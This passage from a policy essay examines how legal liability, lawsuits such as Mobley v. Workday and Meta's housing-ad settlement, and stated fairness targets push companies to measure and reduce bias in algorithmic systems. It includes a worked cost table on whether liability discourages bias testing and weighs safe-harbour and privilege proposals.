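Liability makes an organisation answer to the people it may have harmed, and lets them demand its records. It can also produce an explicit fairness goal, as it did in Meta's settlement over housing ads. But it is slow, and companies usually start by disputing their responsibility. *Mobley* is nearly four years old and hasn't yet led to a published measurement of how Workday's tools treat different groups. Federal agencies have also retreated from enforcing disparate-impact rules, which leaves more of that enforcement to private lawsuits and the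 states.

Lawsuits also require someone who can sue. A rejected applicant can take a company to court, but when a system damages public debate, no one person has suffered enough to have a case. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that this is why companies' securities filings mention some discrimination risks but hardly ever mention harms to society at large.

Stated goals can still help. LinkedIn made its search results more representative using a target it set itself, so a company can narrow a gap without a court order. Meta's system did much better on housing ads than on job and credit ads. The court settlement covered only the housing ads, but they were also the only ones with a published numerical target, so the difference could be due to the settlement, the target or both.

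Pressure gives an organisation a reason to act, and an explicit goal determines what it will try to change. *Gender Shades* gave the companies it studied a goal of sorts by publishing a table of error rates, which showed everyone which figure had to fall. New York's employers, by contrast, are under pressure to publish a figure but not to improve it.

### Does liability discourage testing?

A common objection to relying on lawsuits is that they penalize companies for testing for bias. If a retailer tests its hiring tool and finds that women get too few interviews, the results could help a rejected woman win her case, while a retailer that never tests has no such results to be used against it. Sumability makes this point about New York, where employers have to publish ratios without knowing how low a ratio the law allows.

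DLA Piper advises employers to have outside lawyers conduct a "privileged review" of their bias audits, which opponents in a lawsuit generally couldn't obtain. But a lawyer told Black and colleagues that legal risk is why some lenders test for bias at all. Liability can therefore encourage or discourage testing, and which effect is stronger probably depends on what the company would do with a bad result.

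Suppose, for example, that there is a 20% chance the retailer's tool discriminates, and that losing a lawsuit over it would cost $10 million. If the tool does discriminate, the plaintiffs have a 5% chance of proving it if the retailer hasn't tested the tool, and a 30% chance if the retailer tested it, found the problem and ignored it. A test costs $20,000 and a fix costs $250,000.

| | Never tests | Tests but ignores the result | Tests and fixes any problem |
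|---|---|---|---|
| Test | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected cost of fixing | $0 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Expected cost of lawsuits | $100,000 | $600,000 | $0 |
| Total | $100,000 | $620,000 | $70,000 |

Here liability discourages testing only if the retailer wouldn't act on the result. But if a fix cost $1 million, testing and fixing would cost $220,000 on average, and the retailer would do better not to test. The best response might then be to make hidden bias easier for others to find. If outside audits or better access to records raised the plaintiffs' chance of proving an untested problem from 5% to 15%, never testing would cost $300,000, so testing and fixing would again be cheaper.

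The example makes testing look less risky for companies than it is, because it assumes that a fix ends the legal risk. Women whom the tool rejected before the fix could still sue and use the test as evidence. Some people therefore propose a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from liability for problems they find through good-faith audits. But a company could run an audit, claim the protection and change nothing. Lawmakers could prevent this by protecting only companies that fix the problem by a deadline and publish the result, though women whom the tool had already rejected might then lose their right to compensation.

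Legal privilege is a less satisfactory answer. It lets the retailer find and fix a problem without giving its opponents evidence, but it also keeps the result from applicants, regulators and other employers that use the same tool. A legal duty to test prevents companies from choosing not to test, but only if they can't decide for themselves whether it applies to them. Employers in New York can largely make that decision themselves.
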